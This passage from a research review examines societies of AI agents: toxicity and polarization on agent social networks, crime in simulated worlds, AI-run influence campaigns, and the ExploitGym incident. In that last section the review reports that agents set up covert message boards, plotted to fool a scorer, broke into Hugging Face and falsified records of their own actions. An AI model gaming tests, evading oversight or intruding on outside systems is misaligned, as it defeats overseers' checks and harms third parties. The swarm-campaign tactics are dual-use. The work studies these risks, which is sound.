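| How they looked for change in agents | Similarity to the profile before and after the most upvoted post | Movement toward popular posts and toward posts the agent commented on, compared with chance | Activity before and after changes to the instruction files |
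| How they looked for shared norms | Recurring patterns and complaints about spam | Agreement on which accounts and posts matter | Downvotes and disagreement in replies |
| Conclusion | Strong response to rewards, active enforcement | No socialization | Instructions drive behaviour, no enforcement |

The observations about norms are compatible, because an agent can complain about spam in its own post without downvoting the spam or replying to it. "Enforcement" is too strong a word for these complaints, because a norm is enforced only when breaking it has consequences, and Feng and colleagues did not measure whether any spammer stopped. There were 305 complaints and almost 600,000 token posts, or about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts.

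The disagreement about rewards is more serious because the teams draw opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. The comparison with shuffled votes makes Li and colleagues' conclusion more reliable for the first two weeks, but it does not show whether agents that stayed longer, or that saved their vote counts to memory, would have adapted.

The lack of enforcement could either hinder or help extremism. Agents that don't punish one another can't force a reluctant member to adopt a creed, whereas the extremists Berger describes police who belongs to their group. But agents that rarely object also leave hostile posts unanswered, and other agents with those posts in their contexts may interpret the silence as agreement.

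### Hostile replies

Feng and colleagues had a language model label posts and comments as hostile if they were openly antagonistic toward another agent. Under ordinary posts, 3.6% of comments were hostile, compared with 13.7% under hostile posts. A hostile early comment also raised the share of hostile replies from 11.1% to 25.9%. The team calls this contagion, but it rarely led to a quarrel, since most hostile comments got no reply and most of the replies were neutral. Agents' comments were also much less hostile than a sample of Reddit comments.

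A result from Zerhoudi and colleagues supports the clustering. In their data, 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts, although only 3.1% of all posts and comments were toxic. If toxic posts attract comments at the usual rate, toxic comments appeared under them about ten times as often as chance would predict. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded instead that commenters brought most of the toxicity with them, because most toxic comments appeared under posts that weren't toxic.

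Hostile comments can cluster in a thread, however, without hostility spreading from one agent to another. Some subjects attract both hostile posts and hostile replies, and one account may write several of the hostile comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the original author had written more than half of the comments. If such an agent posts five insults, hostility appears to spread even though no other agent has become hostile. A fairer test would count only comments from other agents and compare threads on the same subject.

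On Chirper, 31% of agents wrote at least one toxic post during the year, according to Google's Perspective tool for rating toxic language. Toxic agents followed one another slightly more than chance would predict. The assortativity coefficient for toxicity was 0.064, where 0 means agents ignore toxicity when choosing whom to follow and 1 means they follow only their own kind. Comparable human networks had coefficients of 0.125 and 0.150. Toxic posts got slightly less engagement than the same agent's other posts for 80% of toxic agents, but far more for the remaining 20%, so a small group could have an outsized effect on what others read.

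Hashemi and Macy also tested a way to reduce toxic posting, which they call Chain of Social Thought. They showed each of 500 agents a toxic post it had written and asked whether it would share the post again. For half of the agents, the prompt added a step requiring them to first consider the harm the post might do. These agents were 43% less willing to share it. Hashemi and Macy point out that this measures only what the agents said they would do. The extra step also makes the researchers' preferred answer easier to guess, and a sycophantic agent would give it. Showing that the method works would require adding the step to the ordinary posting prompt and counting toxic posts for several weeks.

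### Camps for and against humans

Humans were one of the main subjects of toxic posts on Chirper, where #KillAllHumans became a common hashtag alongside friendlier ones like #SaveHumanity. Posts about humans showed less joy than other posts and slightly more anger, disgust and fear, but also more optimism. Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini label each post about humans as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) toward them, then averaged the labels for each agent. Many agents averaged close to +1 or −1, and the researchers concluded that the network was polarized.

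Averages like these can make one group of agents look like two opposing camps. Suppose every agent writes a positive post about humans 70% of the time and a negative one 30% of the time. If each agent writes only one such post, about 70% of agents will score +1 and the rest −1. If each writes 20, most will score between 0 and 0.8, in a single group. The evidence of polarization on Chirper is therefore convincing only for agents that wrote about humans many times. The scores also combine posts from the whole year, so they can't show whether agents moved toward the extremes or started there.

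Hashemi and Macy also trained a small language model to predict whether an agent leaned for or against humans. Using only the backstory that created the agent, the model had an F1 score of 80.1 out of 100. (F1 combines how many cases the model finds with how often it is right.) Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score to 83.3. The backstory was therefore a good predictor of an agent's opinion of humans, and information about its neighbours improved the prediction only slightly. Even that gain could come from homophily, because agents chose neighbours who resembled them.

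The evidence on politics is similarly mixed. GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge from three political perspectives, classified about 42,600 posts as liberal and 16,500 as conservative. The conservative posts were more toxic. Hashemi and Macy then studied who followed whom among 1,988 agents with a clear political leaning. The network scored 0.78 on one measure of polarization, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for human networks, but its political assortativity was only 0.13, far below the human figure of 0.58. The high polarization score may partly reflect group size, since 84% of these agents were liberal and most would have had mainly liberal neighbours even if they had followed others at random. Assortativity corrects for this, so it is the more reliable measure here, and it suggests that agents sorted themselves by politics much less than people do.

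*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports much stronger sorting in a simulated social network. The agents had the personas of American survey respondents, including their politics, and could post, repost and follow one another. They formed partisan clusters without the kind of recommendation algorithm that critics often blame for polarization. A few accounts attracted most of the attention, and more partisan accounts got more of it. Larooij and Törnberg tested six possible remedies, such as a chronological feed, and found modest improvements at best.

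The personas limit what this simulation shows about agents. An agent told that it is a committed Republican has to decide what such a person would do, and its training text includes many descriptions of partisans who follow their own side. The clusters may therefore reproduce what the model has read about people, which is useful for studying social media but is weak evidence of how agents would sort themselves without assigned politics. Running the same simulation without political personas would show how much of the clustering depends on them. Agents with other personas might still form camps, but based on whatever differences their creators gave them.

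### Worlds in which agents could commit crimes

Emergence AI, a startup that makes AI for businesses, built a setting in which agents could vote on laws, commit crimes and die, whereas agents on a social network can do little except write. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the project, argues that most tests of agents resemble exams, but real agents may run for weeks or months. The company ran five worlds of ten agents, each planned to last 15 days. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed several.

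| World | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | Largely stable democracy |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All ten agents died within a week |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Society collapsed after about four days |
| Mixed models | 352 | Crime levelled off when seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |

The crime counts come from the company, as quoted by IFLScience, and the description of Claude's world comes from Fortune (2026). The totals are hard to compare because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed about 46 crimes a day over 15 days, and Grok's committed crimes at about the same rate over four. The totals make Grok's agents look less criminal than Gemini's only because Grok's world ended sooner, and it was also the deadlier of the two. A low count can also reflect inactivity. Gizmodo reported that GPT-5 Mini's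 agents proposed only two laws and failed to do what they needed to survive.

The most interesting claim is that Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed a few violent ones in the mixed world. If this result holds up, a safety test of one model in isolation could miss behaviour that appears only when its agents interact with those of other models. That behaviour would also be emergent in this reference's sense, because the same agents would act differently depending on what reached them from others.

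A single run of each world can't establish that the mixed world led Claude's agents to commit crimes. The ten agents in a world are not independent tests, because one theft can start a feud that leads to a hundred more crimes. A rerun might have produced a few crimes in the Claude world, or none by Claude in the mixed world. Even if the difference is real, Claude's agents may have copied their neighbours, retaliated against them or run short of something they needed because others had stolen it. Retaliation would resemble the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents stopped cooperating after others had betrayed them. An experiment that surrounded Claude's agents with scripted thieves in some runs and scripted peaceful neighbours in others would help to separate these causes.

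The setting may also have encouraged crime. *Emergence World*, the blog post in which Emergence AI introduced the project, places it in a tradition that includes Demis Hassabis's computer games *Theme Park* and *Republic: The Revolution*. A model that recognises a game may treat theft as a legitimate move, as a human player would, without being any more likely to steal from a company's accounts. The simulation's creators, who include the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, gave a broader explanation, that over long periods agents "do not simply follow static rules mechanically" and begin to explore boundaries. This explanation serves their interests because it makes their platform look necessary. Whether the crimes count as unrequested also depends on what the agents' instructions said about survival and the law.

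### Whether any society formed an extremist ideology

Crime counts in Emergence World, such as the zero in Claude's world and the 683 in Gemini's, can't show whether the agents held an extremist ideology. An agent could rob a neighbour for food without believing anything about the neighbour's group. To meet Berger's definition of extremism, the agents would have to share the belief that their own group could not succeed or survive without hostility toward another.

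The Moltbook studies don't show such a belief either. Feng and colleagues measured antagonism toward individual agents, which may be no more than insults. The agents who complained about token spam had a clear target, but they wanted less spam, and nothing suggests they thought their survival depended on attacking those who posted it. Larooij and Törnberg's clusters did have an in-group and an out-group, but the researchers had assigned the parties, and agents can follow their own party without attacking the other.

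Chirper's #KillAllHumans posts come closest to extremist ideology. The hashtag treats humans as an out-group to be destroyed, and agents used it often enough for it to become a recognisable theme. The posts could still be jokes, role-play based on a backstory, or a slogan that agents repeated because it was in their feeds. Hashemi and Macy measured how negative the posts were, but not whether the agents believed that AI systems needed to harm humans to survive.

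The 4,805 agents without backstories offer the best chance of finding out whether agents came to share an extremist belief that no persona had supplied. If some of them took up the hashtag only after their neighbours had used it, and explained in their own words why coexistence was impossible, that would be real evidence of such a belief.

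## How agents given a shared goal organise an influence campaign

The agents on Chirper and Moltbook had no common purpose. In two other simulations, researchers gave groups of agents a political goal and recorded how they pursued it. The agents came up with some of the tactics themselves, but these experiments can't show whether the tactics would sway real people. Campaigns that AI developers have caught on their own services provide better evidence of that.

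### Ten campaigners among forty ordinary users

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a network resembling X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents were campaigners, prompted to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned toward the candidate's side and half against it. Each run lasted 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share and follow one another. Ballon's news article describes this study.

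The team ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the common goal condition, the campaigners knew the goal and the hashtag but not who their teammates were. In the known teammates condition, the prompt also listed the other nine campaigners. The third condition, collective voting, added a private discussion every five rounds. In each discussion, the campaigners received figures on how their recent posts had performed, and each made three recommendations. A separate agent then counted the recurring ideas and returned the five most common as the group's strategy.

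Most of the measures describe who interacted with whom. The team counted a tie from one campaigner to another if the first had commented on or re-shared the second's posts. Ten campaigners can have 10 × 9 = 90 ties, and density is the share of these that exist. A density of 0.74 is about 67 ties, and 0.89 is about 80. Clustering is how often two agents with ties to the same third agent also have a tie to each other. Reciprocity is how often a tie from one agent to another is matched by a tie back.

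Two further measures compare what the campaigners published. The first uses embeddings to measure text similarity, as in the Chirper study. The second measures the overlap between the posts that each pair of agents re-shared, giving less weight to posts that many agents re-shared. Without that weighting, two agents that each re-shared ten posts, three of them the same, would score 3/√(10 × 10) = 0.3.

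| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective voting | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Text similarity | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Positive tone of comments | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62–0.64 |
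| Overlap in re-shares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing one's teammates works nearly as well as deliberating with them. That is true of the network measures, but these had little room left to rise. A single re-share in 50 rounds is enough to create a tie, so ten busy agents soon fill most of the 90 possible ties. The researchers acknowledge that this saturation could hide differences between the conditions. The overlap in re-shares was far from its maximum, and there knowing teammates produced less than half the improvement that collective voting did (0.03 compared with 0.07). Agents in the voting condition also received performance figures, so their advantage may come from better feedback and not from the discussion.

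The density and reciprocity figures can't both be correct for the same set of directed ties. If 80 of the 90 possible ties are present, ten are missing, and each missing tie can leave at most one other tie unreturned. At least 70 of the 80 ties, or 88%, must then be mutual, but the paper reports 68%. The team may have weighted reciprocity by the number of interactions, or ignored direction when calculating density. The comparison between conditions could still be valid in either case, but the individual values are hard to interpret.

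The 82% in the common goal condition may be the most striking number, because campaigners made up only nine of the 49 other accounts (18%) and didn't know who their teammates were. They probably found each other through the hashtag. An agent told to spread a hashtag will look for posts that contain it, and at first only campaigners wrote such posts. Much of the coordination may therefore not require agents to have a concept of a team. Giving each campaigner a different hashtag for the same candidate would test this.

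### What the humans had already decided

According to the paper's abstract, the agents reproduced the tactics of real campaigns "even without human guidance". That is true only in the sense that nobody told an agent which post to write or re-share during a run. People had chosen the candidate, the hashtag and the team, so the agents were coordinating towards a goal they had been given, although some of the tactics were emergent.

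It is less clear that the agents came up with even the tactics themselves when they knew their teammates, because the paper describes that condition's prompt inconsistently. According to the main text, no condition included explicit guidelines for coordination, but according to the appendix, the known teammates prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the common goal prompt. If the appendix is right, these agents received both their teammates' names and instructions to coordinate, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. An extra condition with the names but no instructions to coordinate would do so.

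The agents explained their choices much as a human campaigner might. One wrote, "I want to retweet this because it has already gained engagement from several teammates." In the voting condition, the groups settled on boosting successful posts, keeping the message consistent, replying to receptive outsiders, promoting one another and using the same key phrases. Orlando and colleagues point out that real influence operations use similar strategies. Guides to social media marketing also give similar advice, and the model's training data almost certainly included such guides.

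How much the agents decided is also uncertain because, according to the appendix, a random number generator determined which actions an agent took, while the model wrote the content. We can still learn something about the agents from whom they chose to re-share, but perhaps not from how active they were.

### The effect on the simulated audience

Better coordination brought the campaigners somewhat more attention. Ordinary users re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the common goal condition, 1.02 times with known teammates and 1.19 times with collective voting. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post in all three conditions, and the campaigners' audience became no more diverse. The average cascade, a post plus all the re-shares and comments that followed from it, grew from 3.84 to 4.56 posts.

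The share of original posts containing the hashtag rose from 42% to 47% and then 54%. This trend is weak evidence, because each condition had only three runs and the standard deviation in the common goal condition was 19 percentage points, more than the whole increase. However, Orlando and colleagues have a natural baseline, which Chen and colleagues lacked in their opinion scenarios. No ordinary user knew the hashtag at the start, so every use of it must trace back to the campaign.

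More than 80% of users who already leaned toward the candidate's side adopted the hashtag within ten exposures. Opponents took longer. But re-sharing a post that contained the hashtag counted as adopting it, and the researchers caution that adoption doesn't imply agreement. They didn't ask users their opinion of the candidate before or after the campaign.

Attention was also unusually easy to get in this simulation. Each agent received up to 100 recommended posts per round, twice the number of accounts on the network, and half came from accounts it didn't follow. A real campaign competes with millions of other accounts for a place in users' feeds.

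### An AI manager and a thousand operators

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger campaign and tracked attitudes as well as activity. Their main experiments had 10,000 civilians, representing ordinary users, and 1,000 operators, all running on Gemma 4 31B. A manager agent read summaries of the campaign's progress and sent the operators private directives, but couldn't post.

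The researchers divided the campaign into ten phases. The operators first studied the population and drafted narratives without posting. They then established their accounts, published the first material, relayed it, joined civilians' conversations and amplified what was already circulating. After a pause to measure the effect, the manager could revise its guidance and return to an earlier phase. The researchers had set this sequence in advance and restricted what agents could do in each phase, so the division of labour came mostly from the design. The agents wrote the narratives and posts and chose among the permitted actions.

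The design's strength is that it pairs every campaign run with a baseline run that has the same civilians, platform and measurement rules, but no operators or manager. Each of two experiments had 13 such pairs. The paper calls the effect directional lift and calculates it as the change in average attitude with operators minus the change without them. This is a difference-in-differences, like the one in the radicalization experiment. A positive lift means that the attitude moved in the campaign's intended direction, even if the aim was to lower it.

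On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns had these effects:

| Target of the campaign | Lift | Measured encounters that changed the attitude | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three effects were statistically significant. About half of the civilians had an interaction involving an operator's account. In the first two campaigns, which ran together, attitudes moved most when the operators began to publish. Trust in institutions moved most during amplification, and the differences between civilians also widened, so some of them may have shifted by more than the average of a third of a point.

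These numbers say little about persuasion, because the civilians did not decide for themselves whether a post had convinced them. When a civilian encountered a post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and a fixed formula changed the civilian's attitude:

Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge found the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is a weight for that civilian. The factor r shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before, λ is the rate at which this attitude can change, d is the direction the post points, and γ is the judge's confidence. Suppose a post against public institutions has p = 0.5, τ = 0.6, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, with u and r both equal to 1. The civilian's trust in those institutions falls by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024 points. If the researchers had set λ to 0.2, the same post would have lowered it by 0.048 points.

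Under such a rule, a thousand accounts pushing in one direction will almost inevitably move the average that way. How far it moves depends on settings that Olejnik and colleagues chose, and they acknowledge that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They built the system so that others can trace how a post reached someone and vary the assumptions one at a time.

The experiment also does not show how much coordination matters, because the baseline has no operators. A third set of runs, with the same thousand operators pursuing the same goal without a manager or shared plan, would separate the effect of organisation from the effect of volume.

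### The case that swarms are a new kind of threat

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that agents will remove the limits that held back earlier influence campaigns. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

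Older bots could be detected because they repeated the same text with the same timing. An agent with a persistent identity and a memory can spend months in a community, learning its slang and talking about other things before it raises politics. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies this to African politics, where operators could combine cultural and political cues so that a persona passes for a member of the group it targets. A swarm can also adapt by testing many versions of a message and spreading the ones that get a response, much faster than a human team could.

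Schroeder and colleagues consider false consensus the central danger. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it, which is reasonable if the peers made up their minds independently. Ten accounts controlled by one operator are no better evidence than one account, but a reader who can't tell they are linked will count them as ten independent opinions. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) calls the result "synthetic consensus". In conformity experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents showed a similar weakness, following whatever majority the software displayed to them.

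Schroeder and colleagues also say that a swarm could develop its own norms and abandon the constraints its operators built in. They base this on the tipping points that Ashery and colleagues found in naming games, which are very different from political campaigns. They present the harms they describe as conditional, and expect them to be worse where platforms reward engagement without checking who is behind an account.

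### Why more content may not mean more influence

Sceptics accept that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but doubt that writing was ever the main obstacle. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that political views are hard to change, people distrust political messages in general, and any message must compete for scarce attention. Some evidence for AI's persuasive power, it notes, comes from participants who were paid to talk to a language model, but voters scrolling through a feed have no such reason to keep reading.

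In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, the best-known influence campaign from before generative AI. However, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this as an example of the limits of human-run operations, since people are expensive and slow to adapt. It fits the sceptical view at least as well, because if most of the content goes to the same small audience, producing ten times more of it may only give that audience more to read.

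The strongest reply to the sceptics is that swarms would also automate distribution and trust-building, by joining communities and earning a reputation there. The disagreement is therefore about whether fake accounts can win strangers' attention and trust at scale. Neither simulation can settle this, because Orlando and colleagues gave every post a generous chance of appearing in a feed, and Olejnik and colleagues represented trust as a number in a formula.

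### Campaigns that developers have caught

Real campaigns offer a partial test. Developers publish reports on operations that misused their models, and OpenAI rates each one on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to Category 6. Here are four of the better-documented cases:

| Campaign and date of disclosure | What the AI did | What people did | Audience |
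|---|---|---|---|
| "Influence-as-a-service", 2025 | Wrote posts and decided when over 100 accounts would comment, like or share | Clients set the political aims | Accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Ran a fake think tank and filled its site with other people's papers | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers (low Category 3) |
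| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Polished articles, drafted pitches to editors, wrote comments | Posed as seven journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets (Category 4) |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Mostly wrote internal reports, plus some fake material | Ran another fake think tank and impersonated a Peruvian education authority | Public comments from politicians in several countries (Category 5) |

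The first case, which comes closest to a swarm, is a commercial service that Anthropic found using Claude to run social media personas, each with its own political leanings. Candid.Technology reports that the clients' interests ranged from Europe to Iran, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and that Anthropic could not link the service to any state. The campaign was goal-directed, since people chose the politics and the model made the tactical decisions. AiNews reports that the accounts liked, shared or commented on posts by tens of thousands of users. That figure doesn't measure how many of those users noticed or changed their minds.

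In the other three cases, the AI had a much smaller role. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising their site and to remove wording that might identify them as Russian speakers. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of real academics' work. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed developers' reports on misuse in general and similarly found that the culprits mainly use language models to speed up work they were already doing.

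The October cases reached the largest audiences by using people and institutions that others already trusted. Dark Clark's operators hired Latin American researchers who, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, did not know whom they were working for. The operators say they also tricked Peruvian schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

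Campaigns that relied on their own accounts usually did worse. OpenAI found in 2025 that one Russian operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views, but there was no sign that anyone had shared the videos. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two China-linked campaigns. One criticised American data centres and did not spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI rated the other, about technology and tariffs, Category 1. Editors published articles from the Iranian operation behind Bogus Bylines, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operation's social media comments got little engagement.

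KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew the same comparison and found that placing stories in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did. This supports the sceptics, because lack of access to an audience was what limited the operators. It is also a warning that AI could help operators most with placing stories, because an agent that can write a convincing pitch to every small news outlet in the world needs only a few editors to accept it.

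Claims of success need some caution because much of what OpenAI knows about Dark Clark comes from the operators' reports to their superiors. The operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they hadn't been involved in but could take credit for. OpenAI couldn't confirm everything they claimed, though a Peruvian outlet reported that one of the school events took place.

The record is also incomplete because developers can see only what happens on their own services, and anyone can download and privately run the models used in both simulations. A swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be among the hardest campaigns to notice. The lack of a documented swarm is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists.

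*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's capability tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which used a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The model met 59.5% of 70 success criteria in a voter suppression scenario and 42.1% in one about inflaming social divisions, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself. The definition of a swarm requires those abilities, but the assessment dates from April 2026 and covers one developer's models.

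## How agents organised themselves without being told to

In the two simulated campaigns, agents worked as a team because researchers had set them up as one. In 2026, agents on real systems formed groups that nobody had planned. OpenAI's agents did so inside the company's network and on a public wiki, and in a Google DeepMind experiment, agents that were supposed to collaborate split into cheats and protesters. In all three cases, many agents faced the same obstacle and could get around it in the same way. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote of a "collective" and gave up their own chances for it, but their recorded reasoning reads more like a calculation about a test than an ideology.

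### From an impossible task to a message board

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. METR, which worked with Redwood Research to investigate what followed, reports that the instructions ruled out any other route. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so an agent given one of them could only fail or cheat.

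OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Agents that were looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, set up what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, guessed that other agents might have the same problem, and left a request for ideas where they would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

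Agents made several boards like this one, so the idea didn't depend on one unusually inventive agent. Other agents had opened a different board in the same store five hours earlier, though fewer used it. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had been improvising such boards since at least May. OpenAI erased one on 6 July when it replaced the store for security reasons. It hadn't noticed the board, according to Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Thousands of near-identical agents with similar problems and the same store were likely to come up with the same idea more than once.

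This was an unrequested case, because the agents themselves added the secret channel and everything they did with it.

### Names, mailboxes and vetoes

The agents soon developed conventions for talking to each other. They took handles, often based on their task numbers, marked each message as a question, an answer or a result, and said where to send replies. Agents with the same task looked for their "exact duplicates" and formed teams.

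METR could trace how one of these conventions spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for itself, but no one ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long, and it asked others to leave replies in its new mailbox. Minutes later it tried to answer a colleague the same way and found that the colleague had no mailbox. The colleague first used the idea about five hours after that. Another agent then saw someone else's mailbox, copied the pattern, and eventually had 124 entries in its own. Agents therefore invented the mailbox at least twice before others demonstrably copied it. Studies of Moltbook and Chirper could rarely tell parallel invention from influence because they had only the agents' posts, whereas METR also had the agents' reasoning.

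Other rules governed shared work. A file or project could have an "owner", and agents could call a HOLD or a VETO. In one team, an important file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, heard no veto and put the copy in place. The owner later thanked it. The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published signing keys by the end of that day.

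These habits resemble those of human software teams, which probably feature heavily in the models' training data. But the agents also used them to decide what they were allowed to do. One agent had obtained credentials for an outside cloud service and reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that there were no HOLDs and that the board didn't prohibit using the credentials. It treated the lack of objections from other agents as permission, though they had no right to give it.

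### Coordinators and recruits

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had inferred from the research paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. Those that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would never accept a later success. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags for full marks and stopped.

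PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work longer before its run ended. METR calls this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board fell from perhaps 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed part of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

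That made it influential but not a commander. Other agents led the later attack, and no human or agent had put any of them in charge. Good notes and plenty of remaining time seem to have been enough to make an agent a coordinator.

Some experiments were likely to crash an agent or force it to end its run, so a lone agent had no reason to try them. PHASEONE[big] therefore appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, and added, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It apparently went through with the experiment, although METR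 did not confirm this.

Recruiters could also persuade agents with more to lose. EARLY[big] still had a very large budget and wondered whether sacrificing itself would forfeit its chance. Others urged it to do so at once, and it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In another case, an agent gave the go-ahead only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

The recruiters appealed to a promise, to fairness and to the good of the many, which would also work on people. Their best argument, that poisoned agents had no score left to lose, depended on the mistake about the scorer. If METR is right that no one checked the transcripts, a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The recruiters would then have talked agents out of passing without lying to them, because they believed the argument themselves.

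Agents avoided some risks. The agent that first proposed one kind of dangerous experiment prepared a more ambitious version, but dropped it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high. When a volunteer in a different experiment went silent, other agents told everyone not to repeat what it had done. Still, METR found that agents were generally willing to share discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. It noticed no attempts to benefit from others' work without contributing, and very few explicit trades.

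### Why nine in ten joined the attack

On 11 July, agents from the board broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents also found ways to falsify records of their own actions.

Participation jumped from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after an agent confirmed that a first break-in method worked. The higher figure covers only the 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them may have helped only briefly. In total, about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part.

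Even the 533 were far from typical. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board (1,200 out of at least 20,000). Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes what happened when agents inclined to cheat met others like themselves. It is unknown how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same invitation.

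METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive they expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
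| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels. If they are roughly right, nearly every agent had a reason of its own to join, and only about a fifth mentioned the others' welfare.

This doesn't rule out peer pressure, because an agent can copy its peers and still give the scorer as its reason. In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents moved toward the majority they were shown even with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. One agent in the attack did mention its peers. It acknowledged that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

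Participation may have jumped because most of the agents heard that the method worked, not because many others had already joined. This is a simpler explanation than a tipping point like those in the naming game, which the jump resembles. A letter in that game is worth choosing only because others choose it, whereas a working break-in is useful to any agent that wants what is inside, however many others are using it. Researchers could test the explanation in a sealed simulation by showing every agent the same proof that the method works while varying how many peers appear to have joined.

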